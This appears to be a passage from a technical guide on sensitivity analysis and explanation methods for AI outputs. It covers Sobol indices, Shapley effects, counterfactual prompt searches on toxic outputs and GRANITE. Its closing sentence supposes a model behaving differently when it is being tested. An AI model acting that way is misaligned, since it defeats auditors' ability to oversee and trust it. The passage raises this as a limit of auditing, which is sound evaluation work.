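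When inputs are correlated, an input's Shapley effect does not always lie between its first-order and total Sobol indices. Iooss and Prieur analyse the model X₁ + X₂X₃, where X₁ and X₃ are correlated. If all three inputs have a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.7, X₃ has a first-order index of 24.5%, a total index of 25.5% and a Shapley effect of 29%.

### What the single figure hides

A Shapley effect doesn't show interactions. Suppose a chatbot fails only when five independent and equally rare conditions all hold. Each condition has a Shapley effect of 20%, the same as if each one added an equal amount to the score by itself. First-order and total indices would show that the conditions interact.

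A Shapley effect also hides the role of correlation because it mixes interaction with dependence, which Monteiro and colleagues list as a limitation. In the earlier loan example, ethnicity had a first-order index of 64% and a total index of zero in the model that used only neighbourhood. In the model that equalised approval rates, its first-order index was zero and its total index was 64%. With two inputs, the Shapley effect is the average of the two indices, so ethnicity gets 32% in both models, and an auditor who saw only that figure could not tell the models apart.

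Several newer measures show interactions separately again. To do this, Rabitti and Borgonovo extend Shapley effects to groups of inputs in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*. For single outputs, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) lists indices that divide a prediction among interactions up to a chosen size. If that size is large enough, these indices recover the separate terms of an additive model, but they also produce the long tables that using one number per feature was meant to avoid.

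Shapley effects can also take a lot of computation. Ten correlated features form 1,023 groups and can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. Song, Nelson and Staum developed a random-sampling algorithm to make the calculation feasible in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016). Iooss and Prieur instead used a surrogate model, which gave satisfactory estimates on a test function after 200 runs of the original function. The estimates quickly got worse when the surrogate was less accurate.

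If the features are independent and the analyst already has the variance of each component, the analyst can compute Shapley effects without querying the model again. It makes sense to report them in addition to the first-order and total indices.

### Finding a change that prevents one failure

Counterfactual explanations start from a single bad output. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) search for a set of words or sentences whose removal brings the rate of bad outputs below a threshold. The set must be minimal, meaning no smaller set within it would be enough.

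The search first runs the original prompt many times to estimate how often it fails. It then replaces each word in turn with underscores and runs the prompt again. If replacing a word brings the failure rate below the threshold, that word is an explanation by itself. The search then tries pairs and larger groups of the remaining words. With 100 responses per version, a 20-word prompt requires 2,100 responses before the search reaches pairs.

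Goethals and colleagues tested this on toxic text from two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. They ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each, and most never led to a toxic response. For the prompts that most often led to one, they looked for changes that would bring the rate below 5 in 100. Changing one word was usually enough, and the explanations averaged 1.1 words for both models. Most prompts had four or five different explanations, and the search could return at most five.

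Llama produced toxic text in 9 of 100 runs on one prompt, about a call by the website Breitbart to fly the Confederate flag. Masking "Bannon", the name of the site's former head, with underscores reduced this to zero, and so did masking "Under". The word "Under" seems unlikely to have made the text toxic, so the underscores themselves may have changed how the model continued the prompt.

Chance can also produce false explanations. OLMo's responses to the same prompt were toxic in 6 of 100 runs. If the true rate was 6%, another 100 runs of the unchanged prompt would give fewer than five toxic responses 28% of the time. A word with no influence could pass the test this way, so a developer should repeat the test on any word before acting on the result.

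Tests on new prompts give mixed support. In a study of political slant, replacing the words from the explanations with synonyms in 100 headlines that the search had not used reduced the share of OLMo's articles that a classifier labelled right-leaning from 50% to 31%. For stories, paraphrasing the sentences that the search had picked lowered the average negative-sentiment score from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences also lowered it, to 0.31.

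### One prompt or many

Counterfactuals can separate cases that Sobol indices cannot. As shown earlier, an assistant that fails only when two features are both present can have the same indices as one that fails when either is present. If a request has both features, removing either one prevents the first assistant's failure, so that failure has two counterfactual explanations of one feature each. Preventing the second assistant's failure requires removing both features, so it has a single explanation containing both.

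Local explanations suit someone who has to fix a particular prompt. If a company's customer-service prompt sometimes leads to abusive replies, its developer needs to know which sentence to rewrite. Knowing that tone accounts for 30% of the variance across thousands of prompts would be little help. Similarly, a person who has been refused a loan needs to know the reasons for that decision. Goethals and colleagues cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions.

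Sobol indices are better for ranking factors across many prompts. Goethals and colleagues combine their explanations by counting how often each word appears in them, relative to how often it appears in the prompts. But these counts come only from prompts that already failed, and they do not show how much of the variation in the failure rate each word accounts for. A developer could use Sobol indices to find that language and topic interact strongly, then run a counterfactual search on a few of the worst prompts.

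### Why explanations disagree

Two methods can rank the same features differently without either being wrong. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces such disagreements to how each method fills in missing features, which matters when features are correlated, and to how much of each interaction it counts. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish pure measures, which ignore interactions, from partial measures, which divide them among the features involved, and full measures, which count them entirely. First-order indices are pure, Shapley effects are partial, and total indices are full.

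One example in *GRANITE* uses a model with the term 3X₁X₂, where X₂ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The pure effect of X₁ is zero because the two cases cancel out, while its full effect is 3X₁X₂. Within the cases where X₂ is 1, both effects are 3X₁, and within those where X₂ is −1, both are −3X₁.

The *GRANITE* method looks for such splits automatically. It tries dividing the data at different values of each feature, keeps the division that most reduces the disagreement between two chosen methods, and repeats this within each part. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on three types of model that predict hourly bike-share rentals. One split left 21% to 42% of the original disagreement, and three levels of splitting, which allow up to eight regions, left 2% to 16%.

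The first important split was between working days and other days. On working days, people rented bikes mostly during the rush hours, and on other days mostly in the afternoon. A single curve for the hour of the day had averaged these patterns together. Whether the day was a working day mattered only through interactions, so a ranking by first-order indices would have put it at the bottom.

A tester could split the medication assistant's requests by units. The risk is 8 percentage points higher for a child patient when the units are familiar and 68 points higher when they are unfamiliar. Within each group, the patient's age is the only feature left, so its first-order index, Shapley effect and total index are all 100%. These percentages don't show that one group is far more dangerous.

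Sobol indices can show in advance how much pure and full explanations of single outputs will differ. Herbinger and colleagues proved that, for independent features, the average squared difference between the two equals the gap between total and first-order variances, summed over the features. For the assistant, this sum is 46% of the variance.

Splitting the input space into regions works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. If an effect changes gradually, the method may need too many regions to interpret. Agreement between two methods also doesn't prove that they are accurate, since they may agree because they rely on the same unrepresentative sample of prompts.

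### Limits of the indices and what to do about them

A Sobol index doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the output, because its calculation involves squaring. Il Idrissi and colleagues give the simplest case, a weighted sum of independent inputs, where each index is the square of a standardised regression coefficient. Coefficients of +0.6 and −0.6 therefore both give an index of 36%.

The remedy is to plot the component functions next to the indices. A bar for each value of the feature is enough to show a main effect, and a small table can show an interaction between two features. Ferrere and colleagues compared their estimated main effects with SHAP plots on real datasets and found strong overall agreement. But main effects alone are not enough. In the pounds and kilograms example, both main-effect plots would be flat, and only the table for the pair would show when the assistant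 fails.

The indices also cover only the features the tester chose. If the tester varies topic and language but the chatbot's failures depend on an unusual phrase, the phrase will not appear in the results. The tester can measure how much is missing by writing several prompts for each combination of features and sending each prompt more than once to estimate the sampling noise. After subtracting that noise, any remaining differences between prompts with the same features must come from something the features do not describe.

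Suppose the chosen features explain 20% of the variance, unnamed differences between prompts explain 50%, and sampling noise makes up the remaining 30%. A report that lists only each feature's share of the explained 20% would make the analysis look complete. Reporting all three figures shows that the features leave most of the systematic variation unexplained. The tester can then look for new features by reading the prompts whose results differ most from the others in their group.

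This check misses any feature that never varies, such as a fixed system prompt, or that always changes along with a chosen feature. Finding the effect of a suspected feature then requires an experiment that varies it separately.

Finally, the indices describe how outputs depend on inputs. They don't show what happens inside the model or what in its training caused the behaviour. A chatbot might comply with harmful requests more often in a rare language because it was trained on few safety examples in that language, or because it fails to recognise the requests as harmful. The index could be the same in both cases. A developer can use the index to decide where to look, then examine the model's activations on those prompts or retrain a copy with more safety examples in the language, but an outside auditor usually can't do either. If the model behaves differently when tested, any audit that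 relies on queries will also give misleading results, whichever method the auditor uses to explain them.
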